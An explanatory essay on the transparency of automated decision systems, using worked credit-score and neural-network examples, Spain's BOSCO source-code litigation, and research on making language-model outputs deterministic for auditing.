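# System transparency of AI models: what disclosing inputs, weights and internal structure can show

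## What it means for a system's logic to be transparent

System transparency is access to information about an automated system's logic, meaning the inputs it uses, how it combines them, and the conditions under which it would give a particular result. It matters because organisations use software for many decisions, such as scoring loan applicants, calculating welfare benefits and picking claimants to investigate, and a person who gets a bad result usually wants to know why. People wrote every rule in some of these systems, while others rely on a model that a computer fitted to data. Even the developers of the largest models cannot fully explain how an input leads to an output.

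Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021), in *AI in Financial Services*, give the term a precise meaning. Writing at the Alan Turing Institute for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), they start from AI transparency in general, by which they mean that people with a stake in a system can get relevant information about it. They then divide the information. System transparency concerns the system's logic, while process transparency concerns how people designed, developed and deployed the system: where the data came from, what tests they ran, who answers for mistakes. System transparency comes down to three questions:

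1. Which inputs does the system use?
2. How does it turn them into outputs?
3. For what input values would it return a given output?

### A credit score with one input

Ostmann and Dorobantu illustrate the questions with an invented credit score:

score = 200 + 0.5 × weekly income

A reader can answer all three questions from this line with school algebra. The system's only input variable (a piece of information it receives) is weekly income in pounds. It halves the income and adds 200, so each extra pound a week adds half a point to the score. A score of 600 requires an income of £800 a week, because 600 minus 200 is 400, and twice 400 is 800. A person on £700 a week scores 550 and needs another £100 a week to reach 600. A 3% pay rise would add £21 to that person's weekly income and 10.5 points to their score.

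Real credit models are much more complex, as Ostmann and Dorobantu point out, and even a small addition changes the kind of answer the third question has. Suppose the lender also subtracts 40 points for each late payment. A score of 600 can now come from £800 and no late payments, £880 and one, or £960 and two. The formula is still easy to read, but the answer is now a list of combinations, and an applicant has to know which ones they can achieve.

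The example works partly because everyone knows what weekly income is. If the input were instead a "stability index" that a data supplier computes from shopping and phone records, the arithmetic would be the same, and an index of 800 would still give a score of 600, but nobody outside the supplier could say what an index of 800 means or how to get one. Ostmann and Dorobantu note in a footnote that a model built on an engineered variable that is hard to make sense of might count as transparent without being fully interpretable. For the three questions, a model is interpretable if its formula lets a competent reader answer them directly. With the index, the reader could answer them only in terms of a number whose meaning they don't know.

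The score's dependence on income is part of the system's logic, but the income figure on file for a particular applicant is process information. If a clerk typed £500 for someone who earns £800, the score would come out at 450 instead of 600, and publishing the formula would not reveal the error. For this reason, Ostmann and Dorobantu hold that fully understanding a decision requires both kinds of information. They list source code among the products of development, under process information, whereas an earlier FCA post on its joint project with the Turing Institute puts a model's code with its "inner workings". The disagreement is mostly about classification, because code is a document from which a reader may or may not be able to work out the logic.

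### Learned models and language models

In a rule-based system, people write the conditions and calculations, such as an instruction to flag every transaction above £10,000 for human review. A learned model contains numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to data. In a common form of training, the computer starts with arbitrary parameters, then repeatedly runs the model on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it.

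A model can be learned from data and still be easy to read. The 200 and the 0.5 in the credit score could have come from a committee or from thousands of repayment records, and the formula would look the same. But if the 0.5 was learned, nobody chose it for a reason. Explaining why it is 0.5 and not 0.4 requires looking at the data and the training, which again is process information.

A neural network is a learned model made of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (for instance, replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of parameters, trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the input text into words and fragments of words. The network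 then computes a probability for every word or fragment that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Some developers publish such models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides all the parameters, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the output probabilities for any input. Anyone with suitable hardware then has the complete formula. But a developer can release the whole formula and disclose little about the process behind it, or do the reverse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on the information they make public, put Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half although all three release their models' parameters, while Writer scored highly without releasing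 any.

### Two meanings of "weight"

Engineers also call parameters "weights", which is where "open-weight" comes from. In ordinary speech the weight of income in a decision is how much income counts. It is safer to call this second thing the input weighting. In the one-line credit score the two coincide, since 0.5 is a parameter and also the number of points that a pound of income brings. In a neural network they come apart, and a very small one is enough to show how. Let it score applicants on income, in hundreds of pounds a week, and debts, in thousands of pounds, with two units in a first layer and the score in a second:

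- A = 2 × income − 3 × debts, or 0 if that is negative
- B = 3 × income + 1 × debts − 18, or 0 if that is negative
- score = 200 + 25 × A − 10 × B

Here is what an extra £100 a week does for four applicants:

| Weekly income | Debts | A | B | Score | Score with £100 more | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | £1,000 | 5 | 0 | 325 | 375 | +50 |
| £800 | £1,000 | 13 | 7 | 455 | 475 | +20 |
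| £300 | £3,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| £600 | £5,000 | 0 | 5 | 150 | 120 | −30 |

None of the changes in the last column is a parameter of the network. The weighting of income is calculated by multiplying the parameters along each route from income to the score, then adding up the routes, leaving out any whose unit stands at zero. The route through A gives 2 × 25 = 50, and the route through B gives 3 × −10 = −30. The first applicant has only A switched on, so the weighting is 50. The second has both, which gives 20, the third has neither, which gives 0, and the fourth has only B, which gives −30. The network therefore has no single weight for income, because the weight depends on which units are switched on for each applicant.

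The third question also has a stranger answer. An applicant with £5,000 of debts scores 150 on £600 a week, but as income rises from there the score falls, then climbs back to 150 at £975. Ostmann and Dorobantu describe something similar in real modelling, where a simple model of loan default may be built on the assumption that more income can only reduce the risk, while a more complex one may pick up conditions in which higher income goes with higher risk.

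With eight numbers, a person can do all this in a few minutes. Two units that can each be on or off allow four cases. Fifty units with fifty or more inputs can allow up to 2^50 cases, which is more than a quadrillion, and a network of that size is tiny by current standards. As networks grow, people eventually can't get answers from the formula, even though each line is as simple as the three above.

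### Where opacity comes from

Size is only one reason people fail to learn how a system works. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separates three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful. The distinction has lasted because each form needs a different remedy.

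Secrecy is the obstacle to transparency that is easiest to understand. A supplier may treat its formula as a trade secret, so that even the bank using it cannot examine it. According to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), many AI companies still do not share basic facts such as a model's size and architecture, and developers may cite safety, security or privacy to justify limited disclosure. Whether or not those reasons are sound, disclosure would remedy the secrecy, and a regulator or a court can order it.

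Disclosure is less useful to readers who lack the training to understand what is disclosed. Ostmann and Dorobantu therefore treat interpretability as relative, since some models can be understood with basic statistics and others require advanced knowledge of machine learning. The same formula can be clear to an actuary and incomprehensible to the person who was refused because of it. That person needs a plain-language explanation or an expert acting on their behalf.

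Neither remedy helps with the remaining case, inscrutability. Experts can read an inscrutable model's full formula but still can't answer the three questions. Ostmann and Dorobantu note that they can usually name its inputs and describe its general structure, but this tells them far less than they can learn from the one-line credit score. Inscrutability is hard to separate from lack of expertise. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) observe that a person competent to understand a model may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections to check or because the developer replaces it before the review is finished. They exempt rule-based systems from this concern because they consider them "generally transparent". This is a weaker claim than saying that deterministic systems, which always give the same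 output for the same input, are transparent by definition.

When a formula is inscrutable, people can still change the inputs and watch the output, or use feature attribution, a family of methods that give each input variable a share of the credit for one output. Ostmann and Dorobantu judge that such indirect methods can give reliable answers to the third question, but often only uncertain or incomplete ones to the second. That seems right, because each trial of a changed input establishes a fact about the system, but it is hard to infer the underlying rule from a few hundred such facts.

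Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and decided that it was fit for that purpose, and outsiders can examine the purpose, the design choices, the tests and the outcomes. If a company cannot tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, that is a result of how the system was designed, not an inevitable result of complexity. Kroll also doubts that explaining a system's mechanism brings much understanding, since the explanation can focus on how a tool ran and miss whether anyone should have used it.

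Much of this is a good argument for process transparency. A lender that never checked its model against reality has a problem that no formula would fix, and "the computer is too complicated" is a poor excuse for it. But Kroll reaches his conclusion partly by changing what needs to be understood. He concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, and the applicant with £5,000 of debts is asking about the mechanism. Design documents and test results would not tell this person that a pay rise lowers the score.

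### What a reader would have to be able to do

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes several tests for whether people can understand a model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

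A model can pass one test and fail the other. The two-unit network is simulatable, as the table shows, but unit A stands for twice the income less three times the debts, a quantity that is hard to interpret. A linear formula with ten thousand plainly named inputs would be the opposite case, because each term is clear but there are far too many to work through. Many people still resist Lipton's conclusion that linear models, decision trees and rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, and that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

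Even a parameter that is easy to understand can mislead readers. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative parameter depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Old and sick people are presumably more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so a model without age as an input may associate vaccination with higher risk. The parameter correctly describes what the model computes, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a fact about vaccines.

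Lipton has a further category, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by Lipton's categories but describes algorithmic transparency as the mathematical path from input to output being fully open to scrutiny. Every open-weight language model would seem to fit that description, whereas Lipton said that deep learning methods lack algorithmic transparency.

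Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that simulatability is too weak a standard for transparency. Following one path from an input to an output is not enough to call the whole model transparent, because the path might be an easy one, such as one where the input immediately produces an error message. The small network also has an easy path. For the applicant with £300 a week and £3,000 of debts, both units are at zero and the score is 200. Anyone can check that calculation, but it shows almost nothing about how the network produces the other three scores.

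Creel, a philosopher of science, asks what skilled people with full access to a system can still fail to understand about it. She distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, knowing how it is realised in code, and knowing how it ran on a particular occasion.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs, for instance that the score is 200 plus half the income. Structural transparency is an understanding of how the code realises that algorithm. Even experts can have the first without the second. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same function with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors previously unknown to the field. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. Creel's examples include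 cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. In a credit office, a more likely example is a clerk entering £80 instead of £800, which produces a score of 240 even though the formula and code are correct. Ostmann and Dorobantu would class the clerk's entry under process, so their distinction does not match Creel's exactly, but under either approach an investigator would check the record of the case as well as the rule.

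Neural networks fit this scheme awkwardly. Creel writes that an observer who has the input and the parameters could trace how each of a network's thousands of units responds to an image and so predict how the network will classify it, at least for smaller networks. The observer would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. It is therefore possible to follow each step without knowing the algorithm, in the sense of a rule that a person could state.

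### Disclosing and understanding

Transparency is a confusing term partly because writers use it to mean different things. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, take it to refer primarily to the disclosure of a system's technical properties. Lipton uses it to connote some understanding of the mechanism. Ostmann and Dorobantu take a position between these two. They define system transparency as access to information, but add that the information is useful only if it reaches people in a form they can understand and is relevant to what they want to know.

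The difference hardly matters for the one-line credit score, because anyone with the formula can use it to answer questions about the score. It is very large for an open-weight language model. The developer has released everything needed to compute the model's output probabilities, but someone who reads those billions of numbers still cannot say why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. The difference can also appear in much smaller systems. A lender that published the eight parameters of the two-unit network would have disclosed its entire logic, but an applicant with £600 a week and £5,000 of debts could read them and still not see that a £100 rise in weekly income would lower the score by 30 points.

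## A benefits program written as rules: Spain's BOSCO

BOSCO checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households in Spain. It consists only of written rules, which are meant to follow requirements that the government had already published in a decree. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public institutions, spent seven years trying to get its code, even though a system with no learned parameters to interpret should be an easy case for transparency.

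According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute, customers apply for the discount to their electricity supplier. The supplier enters the details of everyone in the customer's household into BOSCO, which runs on a ministry website. BOSCO is connected to official databases, including those of the tax and social security authorities, and checks the application without showing the supplier certain private data. It then returns one of three answers: the customer meets the requirements, the customer does not meet them, or the program cannot carry out the check. Suppliers have to follow the answer, and BOSCO gives no reasons for a yes or a no.

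The rules use only a few facts about the household. The main way to qualify for the discount is to have an income below a limit, which the decree ties to a public income index and adjusts for household size. The limit can rise further if someone in the household has a disability, needs long-term care, depends on electrical medical equipment, or is a victim of terrorism or gender violence, or if a single parent is looking after a child. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on the minimum retirement or permanent-disability pension. Customers whose income falls below a lower set of limits count as severely vulnerable and get 50% off the energy charge instead of 35%.

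### A small version of the rules

The table below simplifies these rules and uses invented amounts. In it, the income limit is €12,000 a year for a person living alone, plus €4,000 for each additional household member, plus a single €4,000 if anyone in the household has one of the special circumstances. A dash marks an input that does not affect the result in that row.

| Large family? | Can the program check income? | Yearly income | Minimum pension? | Answer |
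|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | – | Vulnerable |
| No | No | – | – | Cannot check |
| – | Yes | Half the limit or less | – | Severely vulnerable |
| – | Yes | Above half, up to the limit | – | Vulnerable |
| Yes | Yes | Above the limit | – | Vulnerable |
| No | Yes | Above the limit | Yes | Vulnerable |
| No | Yes | Above the limit | No | Does not qualify |

The system uses the four inputs in the columns, plus household size and special circumstances, which together set the limit. To produce an output, it calculates the limit, halves it, and finds the only row that matches.

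The remaining question is which inputs would give a particular result. A couple with one child and an income of €23,000, for example, doesn't qualify because their limit is €20,000. They would get the discount if their income fell by €3,000. They would also get it on their present income if one of them had a recognised disability or they had a second child, because either change would raise the limit to €24,000. Without such a change, they would need an income of €10,000 or less to get the larger discount.

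As in the two-unit network, the weighting of income varies from household to household. An extra €100 a year would not affect the discount for this couple or for a similar family on €15,000, but a family on exactly €20,000 would lose it. For a large family above half the limit, income has no effect. Unlike with the network, a reader can see from the table where the weighting changes and why. The table also stays short as the number of possible households grows. The six special circumstances can combine in 64 ways, but the rule depends only on whether at least one applies.

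### The argument that written rules are transparent by definition

Some people hold that a fully deterministic system is transparent by definition, and they have a good argument. People wrote every condition in the program, in a language whose instructions have exact meanings. The computer follows those instructions without any randomness, so the same application always gets the same answer. The text of the program is therefore a complete account of its logic, and anyone who reads it can answer all three questions. A human official's written reasons are harder to trust as a complete account, because the official may decide on a hunch and then write down a more respectable reason.

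But the argument needs more than completeness, because the published files of an open-weight language model are just as complete and still leave the second question unanswered. Written rules differ in that a person chose each condition to stand for something, often something a law already names, such as a large family. That is a real advantage, and the argument works for the small table above.

For a system in use, the argument holds only if people can get the text, the text is short and clear enough for them to follow, and "deterministic" means rule-based. Engineers can also make a language model give the same answer every time, but nobody wrote the conditions for that answer. BOSCO is a good test of whether people can get the text, and a partial test of whether they could follow it.

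The government's lawyers used a version of the argument in court, saying that the requirements for the discount are in the electricity law and the decree, not in the program, so nobody needs the code to know the criteria. This would be a good reply if everyone could be sure the program applied the decree correctly.

### Errors that Civio found from outside

Civio began to doubt BOSCO when several rejected applicants got in touch. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), recounts how the government tightened the rules for the discount and required existing recipients to register again by the end of 2018. Nearly 1.5 million people were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. These figures do not show that the software was faulty, because the rules had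 changed and people who never applied could not be approved. But one of the applicants who contacted Civio was a retired widow whom BOSCO had automatically rejected, although FSFE says she was entitled to the discount regardless of her income.

Civio told the courts about two errors. The program denied the discount to widows, and it asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. Under the ministerial order, large families go through the check only if they want the higher discount. Civio writes on its case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, that it discovered the errors in 2019 and that they were significant and kept eligible people from receiving aid.

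The court that first heard the case called Civio's allegation of errors unfounded, and the Tribunal Supremo repeated it as Civio's claim without ruling on it. But in a legal commentary for El Derecho, *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, Susana de la Sierra assumes that the tool had behaved irregularly and that some people who might have been eligible lost out. Something was probably wrong, since Civio had actual cases and could name the groups affected, but its evidence could not show what had caused the errors.

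The small table helps to explain why. Suppose a programmer made the program check income records first and stop if it could not get them. A large family that had not consented to an income check would then get "cannot check" instead of "vulnerable". If the programmer left out the row for minimum pensions, a pensioner above the income limit would get a refusal. She would get the same refusal if the row was there but the program looked up the wrong type of pension, or if the program was correct but her record was out of date. She can't tell from the refusal alone which of these happened, and neither can an organisation she asks for help.

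The Tribunal Supremo's summary of the decree lists people on minimum retirement or permanent-disability pensions as qualifying regardless of income, but does not mention widows' pensions. A widow's right to the discount may therefore have depended on which pensions she drew. Even with public rules and an actual refusal to examine, establishing that the refusal was a mistake takes some work.

### The request for the code

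On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy to release BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other document that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the public body that reviews such refusals. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, because it was neither "contents" nor "documents". It added that release would endanger national security, public security and personal data, and would let others copy a program that belonged to the state.

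In February 2019 the Council decided partly in Civio's favour. It rejected the security arguments, which the ministry had hardly explained, but accepted that intellectual property protected the source code. The ministry had to hand over the rest, and gave Civio a "functional analysis" of what the program does and how, and a set of test cases listing the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

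These documents are the best evidence for the view that Civio did not need the code. In December 2021 a central administrative court in Madrid dismissed Civio's case, holding that the documents showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly. The court overestimated what they can show. They offer what Creel calls functional transparency only if the code carries out the algorithm they describe. A careful reader can find an error in the functional analysis by comparing the analysis with the decree, but this comparison will not reveal an error that a programmer introduced while writing the code. Test cases can reveal such an error only in the situations they include.

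The same court said that when BOSCO could not carry out a check, this was not a refusal, because the applicant could then send in documents. But under the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo later quoted, the supplier rejects the application in that situation and tells the customer the reason BOSCO returned. The order may have changed in the meantime. Either way, someone reading the code would also need to know what suppliers do with each result to explain it to an applicant.

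Civio lost again in April 2024, when a national court, the Audiencia Nacional, rejected its appeal. The judges relied on a report by the official in charge of the unit that runs BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could study the code for an undiscovered flaw, then use it to read or alter applicants' data, including whether someone had a disability or was a victim of gender violence. The attacker might also get into other databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or run scams in the ministry's name.

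The Audiencia Nacional also agreed with the government that BOSCO was only a tool, and that the courts could still review the legality of the decisions it fed into. De la Sierra points out that people have to challenge BOSCO's results under consumer law, because the final step is a private supplier applying the discount to a bill or not. A complaint may well fix one household's bill, but it is a poor way to find an error that affects a whole group, since each person has to suspect a mistake, know the rules and decide to complain without having been given any reasons.

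### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio but sided with the government on copyright. Civio had argued that BOSCO's code was in effect a translation of the law into a programming language and so, like the law itself, had no copyright protection. The judges held that BOSCO is a computer program and that the state owns the copyright.

Under Spain's transparency law, an authority that wants to withhold information has to weigh the harm from releasing it against the public interest in access. The judges found that copyright mattered less than usual here, because it exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, whereas the state had created BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market. They weighed it against the public interest in a program that decided whether people at risk of energy poverty got help.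 They added that conditions such as a confidentiality agreement or a ban on reusing the code could reduce the risk of misuse.

The judges had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure created security risks, but they rejected the conclusion that those risks justified secrecy. A report by Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had stated that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of *any* application more severe. If that were enough to justify secrecy, the judges reasoned, nobody could ever get the code of a public program, and the law contains no such blanket exception. They also noted that BOSCO's code does not contain applicants' personal data, and that openness can improve security by giving developers a reason to take care and letting outsiders find flaws early. They cited as a precedent Radar COVID, the Spanish contact-tracing app, whose code the state had published.

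This answers the general argument convincingly. It would be less convincing if there were evidence of a specific weakness in BOSCO that an attacker could exploit and the ministry could not repair, but the judgment is based on the general risk.

The judges also thought the code mattered even though the decree was already public, because the reasons for an automated decision lie in how the program's developers set the parameters in the code. By parameters they meant the program's criteria, not numbers fitted by training. Access to the code, they reasoned, would let people check whether the program followed the law. They gave this check more weight because Spain had no independent authority supervising such programs. By then the Transparency Council had changed its position on access to algorithms, and it withdrew from the case instead of defending its 2019 decision.

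BOSCO is evidence against the claim that rule-based systems are transparent by definition. For seven years the program was deterministic, but the people it affected could not read it. Even the judgment does not necessarily make the code public. An organisation that reads it under a confidentiality agreement can report errors but may be unable to show the public the lines that cause them.

### Whether anyone has read it

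It is unclear whether the government had handed over the code by December 2026. As of August, Civio wrote on its case page that the ruling gave it access to the complete code and would let it check for more errors. The page listed the functional analysis and the test cases among the documents Civio had made public, but not the code, and it included no findings from the code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), published the same month, described a project, funded with €25,000 from the Digital Freedom Fund, in which Civio planned to map where authorities were failing to comply with the BOSCO ruling and take two or three cases to court. The project's priority targets were algorithms in the social security and employment services, so it does not show what happened to BOSCO's own code.

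So nobody outside the government has publicly used the code to confirm or rule out the two errors. It is also unclear whether an outsider could follow the program, though there are some hints that the essential part is manageable. The requirements take up a few articles of a decree, and at the Supreme Court hearing Civio said that if it couldn't have full access, it would accept just the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check it against the legal criteria. It presumably expected to be able to read that part.

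The rest of the program could be harder to check, and an error might well be there. BOSCO has to find the right people in official databases, retrieve their income and pensions, and deal with missing records. If the part that fetches pensions skipped one type, the decision rules could match the decree word for word and the program would still refuse people who qualified. An auditor would have to follow the data through the whole program, which is closer to what Creel calls structural transparency. Few applicants for the discount are likely to have the programming skills to do that. Lipton's warning that a long enough list of rules can be hard to understand applies to BOSCO too, but no one can tell how much it matters without seeing the code.

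### The line between rules and inference in EU law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes a distinction similar to the one between rule-based systems and learned models. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the ability to infer as a key characteristic of an AI system and excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition take the same approach. BOSCO, as the Tribunal Supremo describes it, would probably fall outside the Act.

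The legal line differs slightly from the technical one. The recital also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as a form of inference, and the guidelines cite early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors supplied. A system can therefore count as AI even if none of its parameters were set by training. The exclusion also only determines which systems the Act regulates, and a program outside the Act may still be secret, badly written or wrong.

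Data-protection law makes no such exception for written rules. In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency classed BOSCO's answers as automated individual decisions under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision about them.

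## A language model made to give the same answer every time

BOSCO was both deterministic and written as rules, so it can't show which property matters for transparency. A language model helps separate the two, because engineers can make it deterministic without writing rules for its answers. The clearest example is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

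The software that runs a language model normally picks each word partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so the same question should get the same answer every time. The company tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

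All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, 11 May 1918. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company changed how the computer grouped its additions, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

### How rounding can change a word

A computer stores most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, and it rounds after each addition. Suppose it can keep only three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

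- If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1230 again.
- If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8. Adding 1230 gives 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

The computer follows the same rounding rule both times, but the order of the additions changes the total.

The order in which a language model adds numbers can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, because the chip has many cores and is most efficient when all of them are busy. With a large batch, each core can work out a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their subtotals. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers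 at quiet and busy times.

Usually this has no visible effect. But if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny change can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

Many engineers had blamed the variation in a model's answers on the unpredictable order in which cores finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. But when it computed one row of a result alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two versions of that row differed.

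That is good evidence that batch size matters, but the company went too far when it said that every step in running a language model is deterministic. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller Qwen model on an NVIDIA chip, one request at a time, and still got different answers until they turned off a standard routine from NVIDIA's software library. In one case a word's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to swap the two highest-ranked words.

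Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For one kind of sum, the software had divided the numbers evenly among as many cores as it needed to keep busy. After the fix, it always split them into pieces of a fixed size, so 1,000 numbers became three pieces of 256 and one of 232. This slowed the software down, and a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers.

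The slowdown from determinism has since shrunk. *LLM-42* (January 2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when a single request in the batch needed determinism. In *Detent* (November 2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues got repeatable answers with only 4% to 17% more delay per token than normal, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They also found that, without such a mode, changing only the load on the server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

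Repeatability is still not the default. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, it is an optional feature in beta, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. Engineers can also lose repeatability when they replace the low-level code. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) checked 83 released programs from projects that use AI agents to write code for graphics chips, and found that the results of 19 depended on the batch.

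### What the repair leaves unexplained

Rounding explains why the model sometimes wrote "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", but not why its scores for the two were so close. The repaired model has the same 235 billion parameters, and they are no easier to read. Someone who gets the same answer 1,000 times knows how the model responds to that exact prompt on that hardware and software. If they add a word to the prompt, they have to run it again. To learn how the model arrives at its answer, they would have to trace its internal steps.

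The repair makes it easier to tell which inputs the system uses. Before the repair, the number of other people's requests was in effect an input that no user could see. The main difficulty, reading the parameters, remains. The two-unit credit network's parameters were hard to read even though the network was deterministic from the start.

### A lottery that people can understand

A random system can also be transparent. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) sets out a lottery for H-1B visas, which let American employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. When there are more candidates than places, the immigration agency draws at random, but better-paid candidates get more entries. Official statistics have four wage levels for each occupation and area, and a candidate gets one entry at level I and four at level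 IV.

Suppose ten people at each level compete for a single place. There are 100 entries, so a person at level I has a 1% chance and a person at level IV has a 4% chance. If an employer raises its offer to one candidate from level II to level III, the candidate's chance rises from 2% to just under 3%, because the pool now has 101 entries.

A reader can answer all three questions, even though nobody can predict who will win and a second draw would probably pick someone else. The inputs are the wage, the occupation and the area. The system turns them into a number of entries and draws one. No wage guarantees a place, so the answer to the third question is a set of odds, and those odds fully describe how the system treats a candidate. A person who loses can't find out why the draw picked someone else, because the draw is random.

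Candidates still have to trust the agency to run the draw as the rule describes. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) warns that an organiser could draw in private, look at the result and draw again if they dislike it.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, which bring together residents to advise on policy, have a good way to prevent this. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that they first publish an anonymised list of possible panels, usually 1,000. They then pick one at random in public, for instance with a lottery machine, so a volunteer on 40 of the 1,000 panels has a 4% chance of serving. The volunteer can check those odds by counting, but can't tell from the list why the algorithm put them on 40 panels rather than 60.

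The table compares these systems with some earlier ones.

| System | Same input, same output? | Did people write the rules? | Can a reader answer the three questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line credit score, learned from data | Yes | No | Yes |
| BOSCO while its code was secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B before the repair | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B after the repair | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted visa lottery | No | Yes | Yes, as odds |

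Determinism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for transparency. The argument for BOSCO-style programs depends on people having written the rules and others being able to obtain and read them, although a short learned formula like the one-line credit score can be just as readable.

### What repeatable answers are good for

Determinism is still valuable because it makes a system much easier to investigate. If BOSCO had refused widows only some of the time, Civio would have found it harder to tell whether the cause was a faulty rule or chance.

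The simplest use of a deterministic model is to check that a provider ran the computation it says it ran. An auditor with exactly the same software versions can run the prompt again and compare the two outputs byte by byte, which is the method in *EigenAI* (2026). A match is strong evidence of where the output came from, but it doesn't show that the answer is fair or true.

Repeatability matters more when investigators change one input to see whether it affects the result. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical AI agent sixteen invented patient cases and ran each one ten times without changing anything. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same case. Its decisions about whether to add a caution about controlled drugs differed in 17.9% of pairs. If an auditor changed a patient's race and 9% of decisions changed, race might not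 have caused any of those changes.

Noise can also hide a real difference. Suppose an agent prescribes an opioid to a white patient in 60% of runs and to an otherwise identical Black patient in 50%. If an auditor runs each patient once, the two decisions will differ half the time. But noise alone would make two runs differ 48% of the time for the white patient and 50% for the Black patient, an average of 49%. The gap of ten percentage points in treatment adds only one point to the rate of disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in general, the addition is the square of the gap, here 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The auditor would do better to compare how often each patient gets the drug over many cases.

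A fully deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same patient if the input is unedited, so any change in the answer after an auditor edits the input must come from the edit. But it may not come from the part of the edit the auditor cares about, because a model may also change its answer when a sentence is reworded without altering its meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the effect of a changed input with the effect of harmless rewording.

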